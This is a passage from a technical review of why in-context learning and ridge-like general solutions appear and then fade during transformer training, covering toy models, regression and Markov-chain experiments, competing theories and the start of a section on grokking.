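| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | (0 + 0.1) × 0 + 0.1 = 0.1 |

Learning *a* alone removes more than 90 percent of the loss, so it helps to learn the faster strategy first. Only *d* can remove the rest, and only if *a* disappears. Keeping both in full is no better than having *a* alone.

The model can move from ICL to CIWL without the loss ever rising. Suppose *a* has reached a fraction *s* of its target and *d* a fraction *t*. The loss is then ((1 − *s*)² + 0.1)(1 − *t*)² + 0.1*s*²*t*². When *d* is half learned, the best value of *s* is about 0.91, and the loss has fallen from 0.1 to 0.048. When *d* is 80 percent learned, the best *s* is 0.38 and the loss is 0.029. When *d* is fully learned, the best *s* and the loss are both zero. In this version of the problem, *a* shrinks slowly at first and then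 quickly.

The formula also shows how the faster strategy can delay the slower one. The part of the gradient that pulls d towards its target contains the first bracket as a factor. This bracket falls from 1.1 to 0.1 as a is learned, so the pull on d becomes eleven times weaker but does not vanish. If μ were zero, it would vanish once ICL was perfect. In simulations that Singh and colleagues ran with μ = 0, the faster strategy became dominant and remained so. This led them to look for training data on which ICL would do as well as CIWL in the long run, and they found that ICL persisted when the context contained the exact image being asked about.

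With μ at 0.1, the simulations reproduced the rise and fall. The vector a nearly reached its target by about 5,000 steps and later returned to zero as d grew. The pattern held for most random starting points, though in some runs the vectors never left the initial plateau.

In the simulations, the error of CIWL unexpectedly rose slightly around the time that ICL was almost complete, then resumed its fall. Singh and colleagues then found a similar bump in the real transformer's loss on CIWL sequences. They suspect that the competition briefly pushes CIWL back, but they do not claim to understand it fully. The match is some evidence for the model, because they had not designed it to produce the bump.

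Most of what the model reproduces, however, depends on assumptions that Singh and colleagues put in by hand. The constant μ makes CIWL better in the end and the penalty α makes the two strategies incompatible, but the model does not explain why CIWL should be better or why eight layer 1 heads cannot go on serving both. CIWL is slow because d has 160 entries, a number not derived from the 12,800 classes or the 20 drawings. The model therefore cannot predict when ICL will fade on a given dataset.

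It also conflicts with one of the transformer results. In the model, b and c have the same targets under both strategies, so the better a network has learned CIWL, the more useful its b and c should be for learning ICL. But in the transformer, layer 2 weights from the CIWL-only run stopped being useful after about 32 million sequences. To account for this, a model would need shared parts whose best values for the two strategies are close but not identical.

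## What happens when both solutions can be written as formulas?

In linear regression, the general solution and the memorising solution both have formulas, so researchers can measure how close a network's predictions come to each at every checkpoint. Singh and colleagues had to infer their network's strategy from specially built test sequences, because no formula gives the exact output of a network that has memorised thousands of handwritten characters.

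### The regression task

The regression problems come from Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each problem has a hidden list of slopes, **w**, which they call a task. An example pairs an input **x** with an output *y* = **w**·**x** + ε, where **w**·**x** means multiplying each number in the input by its slope and adding the results, and ε is random noise with variance σ². The main experiments used eight slopes and sequences of up to 16 examples, all from a single task. The transformer was trained to predict each output from the examples before it, minimizing the average squared error.

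Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew *M* tasks from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these *M* tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. *M* is the task diversity. To test whether the network had learned a general method, they gave it new tasks from the same normal distribution.

A network can do well in training by estimating the slopes from the examples, which also works on new tasks, or by storing the *M* training tasks and using the examples only to identify which one it faces. Both methods need the context, as did the memorised solution in the one-layer network of Dragutinović and colleagues. The contrast here is therefore between general and memorising solutions, not between in-context and in-weights learning.

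### Ridge regression and dMMSE

Each formula gives the estimate of **w** with the lowest expected squared error, under a different assumption about where tasks come from. If they come from the standard normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is a table with one earlier input per row, y is the list of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Without σ²I, the formula would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, most strongly when there are few examples or a lot of noise.

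If the task can only be one of the *M* training tasks, the best estimate is their average, weighted by how well each one fits the examples. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Each pᵢ is the probability that the sequence comes from task *i*, given the examples so far.

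Suppose each task is a single slope, the training tasks are +1 and −1, and σ² is 0.5. Every input is 1, and the outputs happen to contain no noise. If the true slope is +1, the first example has *y* = 1. Task +1 predicts this exactly and task −1 misses by 2, so their weights are in the ratio 1 to e⁻⁴, or about 1 to 0.018. After this example, the dMMSE estimate of the slope is (1 − 0.018)/(1 + 0.018) = 0.964, while the ridge estimate is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667.

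Now suppose the sequence comes from a new task with slope 2. After ten examples, ridge gives 20/10.5 = 1.905. The dMMSE estimate stays at 1, because that is the closest slope among the training tasks.

| True slope | Examples seen | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (training task) | 1 | 0.964 | 0.667 |
| +1 (training task) | 10 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| 2 (new task) | 1 | 0.999 | 1.333 |
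| 2 (new task) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.905 |

The same ranking holds on average when the outputs are noisy. After one example from a training task, the squared error of the estimated slope averages about 0.23 for dMMSE and 0.33 for ridge. For new slopes drawn from the standard normal distribution, the error averages about 0.47 for dMMSE and 0.33 for ridge.

Training therefore favours dMMSE at every finite *M*, because every training sequence comes from one of the *M* tasks. The advantage shrinks as *M* grows, since a large random sample of tasks closely resembles the distribution it came from. In the Omniglot experiments, both strategies gave the right answer on every training sequence. In regression, however, a network that uses ridge has a higher training loss than one that uses dMMSE, so it is more surprising that the network learns ridge at all than that it later stops using it.

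### Loss on new tasks falls and then rises

Raventós and colleagues mainly studied finished networks. The networks' predictions matched dMMSE when there were few training tasks and ridge when there were many, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss. In their main eight-layer transformer, the change came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training data moved the predictions away from ridge below this threshold and closer to it above.

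They also followed smaller, four-layer transformers during training. With fewer tasks than their threshold, which was between 2¹¹ and 2¹², these networks first moved closer to ridge and then away from it, toward dMMSE. For most of them, the step at which they came closest to ridge grew roughly as *M* to the power 0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled the time. Above the threshold, the networks kept moving closer to ridge, even when training lasted four times as long.

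Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, examined this rise and fall more closely and called it forgetting. They trained eight-layer transformers for 500,000 steps with between 2 and 2²⁰ tasks, and found four patterns in the loss on new tasks:

- With 2 to 8 tasks, it never improved, and the network ended up matching dMMSE.
- With 16 to 64 tasks, it improved somewhat and then worsened until it matched dMMSE.
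- With 128 to 2,048 tasks, it fell to the level of ridge, then rose and finished between ridge and dMMSE.
- With 4,096 tasks or more, it reached the level of ridge and stayed there.

The last group may include networks that would have begun to forget with more training. Raventós and colleagues found that, for a transformer of the same size trained on up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, more data still moved its predictions away from ridge. A network trained on 4,096 tasks could therefore match ridge at step 500,000 and still be below the threshold.

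Panwar and colleagues saw forgetting with different model sizes, learning rates and learning-rate schedules. With 256 to 2,048 tasks, larger models forgot more. Forgetting also increased as they raised the number of slopes from 3 to 8 to 16 while keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant.

Loss alone cannot show that a network is using ridge, since another method could have the same average error. Panwar and colleagues also estimated which slopes the network was using. They gave it one context with many final inputs, recorded its predictions, and solved for the slopes that would produce them. They could then compare these slopes with the estimates from ridge and dMMSE.

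### Following every run on the same axes

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) named the effect "transient ridge" in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and studied how it changes with task diversity. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters 24 times, with *M* ranging from 1 to 2¹⁵ and one run with an unlimited supply of tasks. Every run started from the same initial weights and lasted 150,000 steps. Each larger task set contained all the tasks in the smaller ones.

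Because the task sets were nested, they all shared one task, so Carroll and colleagues could test every network on a task it had seen in training. They took 512 sequences from that task and recorded 16 predictions on each, which gave a list of 8,192 numbers for every checkpoint. They saved 2,203 checkpoints per run and analysed the lists from all the runs together.

The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a collection of lists of numbers varies most. They plotted each checkpoint along the first two directions, so that every training run became a curve on the same map. They then added the predictions of ridge and of each dMMSE formula, which they had not used to find the directions. The first direction mostly followed the network's general progress on the shared task, and the second corresponded roughly to the difference between dMMSE and ridge.

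With very few tasks, the curves went straight to dMMSE. As *M* increased, they bent further towards ridge before turning back. With the largest task sets, they went to ridge and stayed there. The loss on new tasks changed in a similar way.

| Training tasks | Loss on new tasks during training | Predictions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest within the first 40 steps | Match dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway towards ridge, then rises | Match dMMSE |
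| 16 to 128 | Falls towards ridge, then rises to dMMSE | Match dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | Falls, then rises partway | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Falls to ridge and stays there | Match ridge |

Loss on new tasks reached its lowest point later when there were more training tasks, at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. The threshold is far lower than the one Raventós and colleagues found, but their networks had more layers and narrower embeddings, and their data had twice the noise variance.

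All the sequences used for the map came from a task in the training set, so the bend towards ridge means that the networks went through a stage of treating even a familiar task much as they would a new one. The loss on new tasks could not show this. The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to the second direction. The networks make these predictions after only two to four examples, which are too few to determine eight unknown slopes, so knowing the training tasks helps most there.

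The shape of the curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions capture only 27.5 percent of the variation and the map changes noticeably if the checkpoints are spaced differently. Principal component analysis can also produce smooth bends from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues warn about this, and treat the bends as meaningful only because they coincide with the turning points in the loss on new tasks. They also used all 8,192 predictions to measure each network's distance to the two formulas, and this measurement does not depend on the map.

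They could not explain why networks trained on 362 or more tasks never switch from ridge to dMMSE, although dMMSE would still lower their training loss. The networks may lack the capacity to store so many tasks, or may lose the ability to change late in training. Training may also have been too short, but the network with 362 tasks had its lowest loss on new tasks at about step 28,300, which left more than 120,000 steps for a switch to begin.

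Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift in linear regression, in predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from one of *M* urns, and in classifying noisy items. They scored each network by its relative distance to the two ideal predictors, from 0 if it matched the general one to 1 if it matched the memorising one. In the one-slope example, a network that estimated 0.9 after one example would score about 0.78. A network equally far from both predictors scores 0.5 whether it lies between them or resembles neither, so they also report the absolute distances.

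### What the predictions leave unknown about the circuits

The regression experiments show that behaviour close to ridge can be transient, but not that a circuit forms and then disappears. Raventós and colleagues chose not to study the mechanism, and Carroll and colleagues leave it to future work. From their evidence, we cannot tell whether the network erased a ridge circuit, reused its parts, or still runs it while something else outweighs it.

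It is unclear how the networks compute ridge-like predictions. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) proves that a transformer with three attention heads per layer can approximate ridge regression at every position. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it does not show that training finds them. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that the heads of trained attention models form positive and negative groups, which together approximate a form of gradient descent on the examples. But these groups appear early and last through the rest of training, and the study does not cover networks with two or more layers.

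The network may also never have a separate ridge circuit that could disappear. In the one-slope example, the dMMSE estimate after one example, plotted against *y*, is an S-shaped curve that flattens near +1 and −1. The ridge estimate is *y*/1.5, the straight line that best fits this curve on the training data. A network that learned this line first and added the curvature later would appear to replace ridge with dMMSE, although it had only refined what it already computed.

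Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that something like this happens in the full task. They trained simple networks that can only reweight a fixed set of random features and so cannot build new circuits. Error on new tasks still fell and then rose, so this pattern alone is not evidence that two circuits compete.

Turnbull and Simon also tested 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks. The sets had the same mean and the same spread in every direction but differed in kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are. With an ordinary random set, the network came close to ridge and then memorised. Reducing the kurtosis to 30 percent delayed memorisation, and with no kurtosis the network kept generalising throughout the run. The number of tasks alone therefore does not determine when ridge fades. The result fits the idea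 that these networks gradually add detail to an early approximation, but it does not identify the components that do so.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether poor memory for the training tasks could explain the general behaviour. They modified dMMSE to treat each stored task as a blurred cloud instead of a point, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. At intermediate task diversity, their transformers still did better than the modified dMMSE, so poor memory is not a sufficient explanation. They also compared the weights of finished networks. Networks trained on many tasks lay in the same low-loss region as a network trained on unlimited tasks, while high-loss barriers separated the unlimited-task network from those trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks. This suggests that the finished general and memorising networks differ substantially inside, but it doesn't show how a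 single network changes from one to the other.

The circuits are easier to see in a closely related task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next state based on the current one. The general solution estimates these probabilities from the sequence, while the memorising solution identifies which training chain produced the sequence. With an intermediate number of chains, the network learned the general solution abruptly and later drifted to the memorising one.

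Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by ablating the connections between components one at a time. The general circuit is an induction circuit that averages over all earlier occurrences of the current state. In the memorising circuit, layer 1 still attends to the previous state, but layer 2 attends broadly across the sequence. The network combines this information into a representation of the whole chain, which later components use to produce the stored probabilities.

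Singh and colleagues found the reverse with handwritten characters, where layer 2 kept its function and layer 1 changed. Carroll and colleagues' networks also have two layers, so tracing their connections before and after the loss on new tasks starts to rise could show whether either pattern holds in regression.

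## Why does training build a solution that it later abandons?

Each training step lowers the loss from wherever the network is, so training need not go straight to the best solution. A theory of transience still has to explain why a general solution appears before a better one, and why it fades although it works. In linear regression, its appearance is harder to explain, because the general solution (ridge regression) has a higher training loss than the one that replaces it. With handwritten characters, the fading is harder to explain, because in-context learning (ICL) already labels the training sequences correctly.

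Singh and colleagues' toy model reproduces both the rise and the fall of in-context learning, but only because they made it faster to learn and slightly worse in the end. Other researchers have tried to derive one or both of these properties.

### Two sub-circuits that learn at different speeds

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) gave a one-layer transformer 100 labelled items, followed by a copy of one of them to label. The items came from a fixed set of *K* random lists of 63 numbers, each assigned one of two labels. The network could label the copy by finding the matching item in the context and reading its label, which is in-context learning (ICL), or by memorising all *K* labels. It learned ICL when *K* was well above 10,000 but only memorised when *K* was well below that.

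To explain this threshold, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which two independent parts each contribute a logit, and the model adds them. One part is an MLP, which sees only the item to be labelled and can memorise its label. The other is an attention head that they reduce to two numbers. The number β sets how strongly the head favours a matching item, and *w* sets how strongly the label it reads affects the output. Early in training, these numbers change at the rates

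d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)(e^β − *c*₂*w*)

dβ/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)*w*e^β

Here *N* is the number of items in the context, and *c*₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone assigns to the wrong label. The factor *c*₂, between 0 and 1, also depends on the MLP. Since β and *w* each speed up the other's growth, ICL develops very slowly at first and then abruptly. As the MLP memorises, *c*₁ falls from about one half towards zero, which slows the growth of both β and *w*. The two parts share no weights, but they still compete, because if the MLP finishes memorising first, almost no loss remains to drive ICL, and it never forms.

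In this model, the time to learn ICL is proportional to *N*. Nguyen and Reddy measured the time to memorise in separate experiments with the MLP alone and found that it grows roughly as *K* to the power 0.7. ICL appears when it takes less time to learn than memorising, so the threshold for *K* should grow as *N* to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Doubling the context length should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times. In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41.

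The MLP could memorise the labels at every dataset size tested, from 500 to 50,000 pairs. So above the threshold, ICL appears because the network learns it faster, not because the network lacks the capacity to memorise.

The model needs another ingredient to make ICL fade. Once ICL has formed, the loss is approximately

*c*₃e^−*w* + λ*w*²/2

The factor *c*₃ starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorises. The second term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, with strength λ. Without weight decay, a larger *w* always lowers the loss, so ICL persists. With it, *w* settles where *w*e^*w* = *c*₃/λ. The table shows the result for λ = 0.001.

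| *c*₃ (falls with memorisation) | Strength of ICL, *w* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

ICL also delays the memorisation that replaces it. At *w* = 5.25, the factor e^−*w* makes the training signal to the MLP about 190 times weaker, so memorisation continues, but very slowly.

In this account, ICL fades because weight decay removes a mechanism that the network no longer needs. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced the fading in their full transformer only when weight decay was stronger on the attention head than on the MLP. They note that a single weight decay setting in a larger network affects both parts, which may explain some puzzling results in the 2023 Omniglot experiments.

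Weight decay is not always necessary, because Carroll and colleagues used none and ridge still faded in their regression networks. The task may explain the difference. In classification, two logits that favour the correct label both lower the loss, so an unneeded one does no harm. In regression, the prediction has to match a particular number. Any leftover contribution from ridge makes the prediction less accurate wherever ridge and the memorising solution disagree, so training to reduce the loss removes that contribution.

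Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions in the full one-layer transformer, and the results fit all of them. One prediction concerned the balance of labels. In a random context, one label is usually slightly more common, and the item to be labelled is slightly more likely to have it. This weak correlation initially pushes *w* in the right direction. When every context contained exactly 50 items with each label, the correlation disappeared and many more runs failed to learn ICL.

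Five of the six predictions are about whether or when ICL forms. Only one, a relation between the losses on ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) sequences, covers the period in which ICL fades, so the theory is better supported as an explanation of why ICL appears than of why it fades. Its assumption of independent parts also fails in the attention-only network of Singh and colleagues, where both strategies used the same second layer.

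### A separate choice for each input

Bryan Chan and colleagues base their explanation on accuracy instead of speed. Their mathematical model contains one predictor that memorises a label for each input and another that averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. For each input, the model learns to use whichever predictor has the lower expected error.

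The memorising predictor improves each time it sees an input. After *n* occurrences, its excess loss is roughly proportional to ln(*n*)/*n*. More training cannot reduce the in-context predictor's loss below a certain level, because it always gives some weight to irrelevant examples.

As an illustration, Bryan Chan and colleagues use ten classes, eight examples in the context, and labels that are correct 99.9 percent of the time. If five of the eight examples are irrelevant, the in-context loss cannot fall below about 0.19. By the leading terms of their formulas, memory gives a lower loss than that after about 120 occurrences of the input. If only one example is irrelevant, the minimum in-context loss is about 0.03, and memory needs about 1,900 occurrences to get below it.

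Training does not directly measure a network's error on unseen data, but the loss on each new training sequence is an estimate of it, because the network has not seen that sequence before. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that common gradient methods, applied to their model, reach an average loss close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

On this account, in-context learning (ICL) appears because the network has seen too few examples of the rare classes to remember them, and it fades as the network sees more. The theory correctly predicts that common classes lose ICL before rare ones. It also fits the attention patterns, since a transformer trained on 1,024 sequences attended to the label in the context, while one trained on about a million attended to the query.

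The theory leaves out the time it takes to learn the in-context predictor, so it cannot explain the long delay before ICL appears in Nguyen and Reddy's networks. It also predicts that ICL fades only where memory ends up more accurate, but on the all-bursty Omniglot data both strategies could in principle be perfect. Singh and colleagues suspected in 2023 that attention in their network was too diffuse to pick out the right examples. That would leave ICL with a small permanent error, and Bryan Chan and colleagues point out that their theory would then predict the fading. But they could not measure which strategy was better, because a network trained as the pure in-context reference may also memorise.

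The loss of ICL on very noisy Omniglot images is harder to reconcile with the theory, because memory never became more accurate than ICL on them. Bryan Chan and colleagues suggest that a real network may have to treat similar inputs similarly, so if it uses memory for the inputs where memory is better, it also uses memory for inputs that resemble them.

They also predict how noisy labels affect which strategy lasts. Suppose there are two labels, each flipped with probability 0.1, and the context holds one relevant example. If the flips in the context and the answer are independent, copying the label from the context (ICL) is wrong 18 percent of the time and recalling it from the weights (IWL) is wrong 10 percent of the time, so IWL should win. If the same flip affects both, copying is always right and recall is still wrong 10 percent of the time, so ICL should last.

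### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible sets of weights instead of settling on one. A region of weights receives more probability if its weights fit the data well and it contains many of them.

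The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its total weight before the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. A lower free energy means a more probable region. Around a solution with average loss *L*, after *n* examples, it is approximately

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n*

In this formula, λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of the solution's complexity, not the strength of weight decay. The logarithm arises because, after *n* examples, a weight that matters can typically move by only about 1/√*n* before the fit becomes noticeably worse. Each such weight therefore shrinks the region of good solutions by a factor of √*n*, which adds ½ log *n* to the free energy. If *k* weights matter and the rest have no effect, λ is *k*/2. Neural networks also have directions in weight space that matter only slightly or only in combination, and the LLC accounts for these.

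Suppose the general solution's loss is 0.01 higher than the memorising solution's, and its LLC is 20 lower. The Bayesian learner prefers the memorising solution once 0.01*n* exceeds 20 ln *n*, near *n* = 19,800.

| Examples, *n* | Cost of the general solution's higher loss | Cost of the memorising solution's complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 170 | General |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | About equal |
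| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | Memorising |

A single formula explains why ridge, the simpler solution, appears early and is later replaced. The complexity term is large compared with the evidence at first, but *n* grows faster than log *n*.

It may also explain why more tasks delay the change. Adding tasks narrows the loss gap between ridge and the memorising solution, and storing more tasks should take a more complex network. In the example, halving the loss gap moves the crossover to about 42,600 examples, and also doubling the complexity gap moves it to about 91,400. With very few tasks, the memorising solution should be both more accurate and simpler than ridge, so ridge should never appear.

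To test this, Carroll and colleagues needed the LLC of each solution. They could not calculate it from the ridge and dMMSE formulas because it depends on how a particular network implements the solution. They estimated it from the finished networks by sampling weights close to the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the LLC is low.

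Among networks that had memorised their tasks, the LLC increased with the number of tasks. As the theory predicts, it passed the value for ridge at about the number of tasks where transience begins. But it unexpectedly stopped increasing above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues suggest is because the trained networks only partly approximated the memorising solution. No network memorised with 362 tasks or more, so they could not measure the complexity of memorising there, and the claim that it becomes much more complex than ridge at high task diversity remains untested.

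They also estimated the LLC throughout training. In some runs with an intermediate number of tasks, the LLC jumped at about the point where the loss on new tasks was lowest, which fits a move from a simple solution to a complex one. With somewhat more tasks, the jump was weak or absent. A late decline in the LLC in all the runs may have hidden the jump.

The formula describes a Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples, whereas gradient descent moves a single set of weights step by step. Carroll and colleagues assume that further training acts like a larger *n*, but they have no rule for converting the amount of training into *n*, even for their own runs of about 154 million sequences. The theory can therefore predict the order of the solutions, but not the step at which one replaces the other.

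For any finite number of tasks, a Bayesian learner would eventually leave the ridge regression solution, so the theory does not explain why some networks never left it. Carroll and colleagues found preliminary support for the possibility that these networks stayed because they had become less able to change. Earlier work on a similar transformer found that many weights collapse towards zero during a late decline in the local learning coefficient (LLC). In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, the ridge solution stops being transient at roughly the number of tasks for which the turning point would fall within this decline.

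The same reasoning could apply to handwritten characters only if the later strategy has a lower loss. It can have a lower loss even when both strategies always choose the right label, because the loss keeps falling as the network assigns more probability to that label.

### A weighted average of two strategies

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the tradeoff between loss and complexity into numerical predictions. They treat the network's output as a weighted average:

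output = *p* × memorising prediction + (1 − *p*) × general prediction

The weight *p* depends on the amount of training, *N*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = γ*N*^(1−α)Δ*L* − Δ*K*

Here Δ*L* is the loss advantage of memorising and Δ*K* is the penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The memorising strategy needs a list of all the tasks, so its compressed size grows with task diversity. The exponent β in Δ*K* adjusts how heavily this size counts. The exponent α makes later training steps count for less than earlier ones, which matches how neural network loss usually falls.

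For each set-up, they fitted only α, β and γ, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula then closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including under conditions not used for fitting. It accounted for 97 percent of the variation on average in linear regression, and did similarly well in the urn and classification tasks.

The formula also gives the time at which the two strategies have equal weight:

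*N*\* = (Δ*K*/(γΔ*L*))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss advantage would quadruple this time. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore expected the time to grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the urn task, although the last two crossovers they measured deviated from the predicted curve because the shift had slowed.

This seems to conflict with the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, where quadrupling the number of tasks only about doubled the time to the turning point. But they timed the start of the fading, when a network was closest to ridge, while Wurgaft and colleagues timed the point halfway between the two strategies. These two times could respond differently to the number of tasks.

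The evidence conflicts on whether high task diversity prevents fading or only delays it. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks slowly moved towards the memorising strategy. Raventós and colleagues, however, had reported that regression networks above their task-diversity threshold kept moving closer to ridge regression. The formula allows very long delays because *N*\* grows without limit as the loss advantage approaches zero.

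A single mechanism that changed gradually could produce the same outputs as two mechanisms whose results are averaged, so a good fit to the outputs does not show that the network contains two. The formula also assumes a preference for simple strategies, and Wurgaft and colleagues regard their link between a strategy's compressed size and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer as a crucial limitation. When they made the MLP blocks wider, networks memorised more. The formula matched this only with a smaller fitted β, and it does not explain why extra width should reduce the penalty.

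### Generalising by underfitting

Turnbull and Simon derive the order of the solutions for a much simpler learner, the kernel machine. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input by comparing that input with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. This is equivalent to fitting weights on a fixed set of features, so the learner cannot create new features during training or form anything like an induction circuit.

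They applied kernel regression to the in-context regression task by treating each sequence as one long list of numbers. The kernels they studied learn low-degree polynomials of this list first. The degree is the number of entries multiplied together, so the new input alone has degree one, and the product of an earlier input, its output and the new input has degree three.

As the number of training sequences grows, the kernel machine passes through three phases:

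1. It learns the degree-one terms and predicts from the average training task, whatever the context contains.
2. It learns the degree-three terms. These multiply each earlier input by its output and add up the results, which gives an estimate of the current task. The estimate also works for new tasks.
3. It learns terms of degree five and above, which pull the estimate towards the nearest training task. The error on training tasks keeps falling, while the error on new tasks rises.

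At the end of the second phase, the estimated task is on average about

mean task + *L*/(*L* + *d* + 1) × (true task − mean task)

where *L* is the number of examples and *d* the number of slopes. With 16 examples and 8 slopes, the estimate covers 64 percent of the distance from the mean task to the true one. The degree-three solution is therefore only an approximation to ridge, and it improves as the context gets longer.

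If the memorising solution is cut off after degree three, it is approximately ridge. Its low-degree terms depend mainly on the mean and spread of the training tasks, while the later ones depend on finer features such as skewness and the heaviness of the tails. Ridge is the best solution for normally distributed tasks, and a normal distribution is fully described by its mean and spread, so ridge lacks the terms that encode the peculiarities of a particular finite set.

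On this account, the learner approaches the memorising solution throughout training, and generalises while its approximation of that solution is still crude. Turnbull and Simon therefore call transience an underfitting phenomenon. The general solution appears because the kernel learns low-degree terms first, and it fades because the higher-degree terms lower the loss on the training tasks.

Their equations matched the kernel experiments, but those used at most 50,000 sequences, and memorisation needs far more. Their networks with fixed random features did reach the third phase. In one experiment, the error on new tasks fell between 100,000 and a million sequences, as the networks learned the degree-three terms, and rose again after about 10 million, as higher-degree terms appeared.

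Another network had to learn only four tasks with three slopes each. Turnbull and Simon chose the tasks so that their mean was zero and their spread was equal in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly after learning the degree-three term, but still had not memorised the four tasks after a billion sequences. Four tasks take very little space to store, so the number of tasks cannot have delayed memorisation here.

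These learners cannot form circuits, so the results weaken any argument for competing circuits that is based only on behaviour, as the argument for transient ridge is. The results are a weaker challenge where researchers have looked inside the network. Attention heads changed their function in the character experiments of Singh and colleagues and in the Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues, and neither change simply added to what the network already computed. Underfitting might still explain the order of the behaviours, while the circuits show how a transformer produces them.

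The derivation also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon believe that the memorising solution contains the general one in other in-context tasks too, but they do not try to prove it. Fixed-feature learners reach the memorising phase only with great difficulty, so the theory does not predict how soon a transformer will reach it.

### Which experiments can separate the theories

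All these theories allow a general solution to appear first and a memorising one to replace it, so observing that pattern again would not help to choose between them. The table lists experiments for which they predict different results.

| Experiment | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the context | Nguyen and Reddy: the threshold for ICL grows as *N* to the power 1.43 | Measured exponent of 1.41 in a one-layer transformer |
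| Remove weight decay | Nguyen and Reddy: ICL persists. The other theories do not need weight decay for fading | Ridge still fades, but in a task where memorising has a lower loss |
| Make label noise shared or independent | Bryan Chan and colleagues: ICL lasts if the noise is shared and gives way if it is independent | A calculation, without an experiment to match |
| Keep the number of tasks but change their statistics | Turnbull and Simon: memorisation starts later if the tasks look more like a normal distribution | Confirmed in regression transformers |
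| Look for the early solution in the finished network | Underfitting: its low-degree terms remain. Replacement: its components are weaker or do something else | Reuse found with characters, unknown for transient ridge |

The experiment on task statistics is the most direct comparison so far. Changing the tails of the task distribution barely alters how much space the tasks take up, so the compressed size that Wurgaft and colleagues use gives little reason to expect a large delay. The result does not count against Carroll and colleagues' explanation in the same way, because their measure of complexity, the LLC, depends on the trained network and might change with the task statistics. Estimating the LLC of networks that have memorised equally large but differently distributed task sets would show whether it does.

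Ablation could test the underfitting account in a regression transformer. If the finished network still computes the general estimate and has only added corrections for the training tasks, removing the components that supply those corrections should restore good performance on new tasks. Removing components should not restore that performance if training has dismantled the general solution. Failure to restore performance would be less conclusive than success, however, because the same components might produce both the estimate and the corrections.

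## Which other early solutions are replaced in small models?

Training sometimes replaces a memorising solution with a general one, the reverse of what happens when in-context learning fades. This happens in grokking, where a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while still failing on new ones, and only much later begins to answer the new ones correctly. Other small networks replace one general method with a better one, or rearrange how they represent their inputs. These cases differ in what happens to the earlier structure.

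### Grokking in modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count restarts from zero at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

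The finished network adds by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, and adding two angles on a circle automatically handles the return to zero. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, it adds up terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

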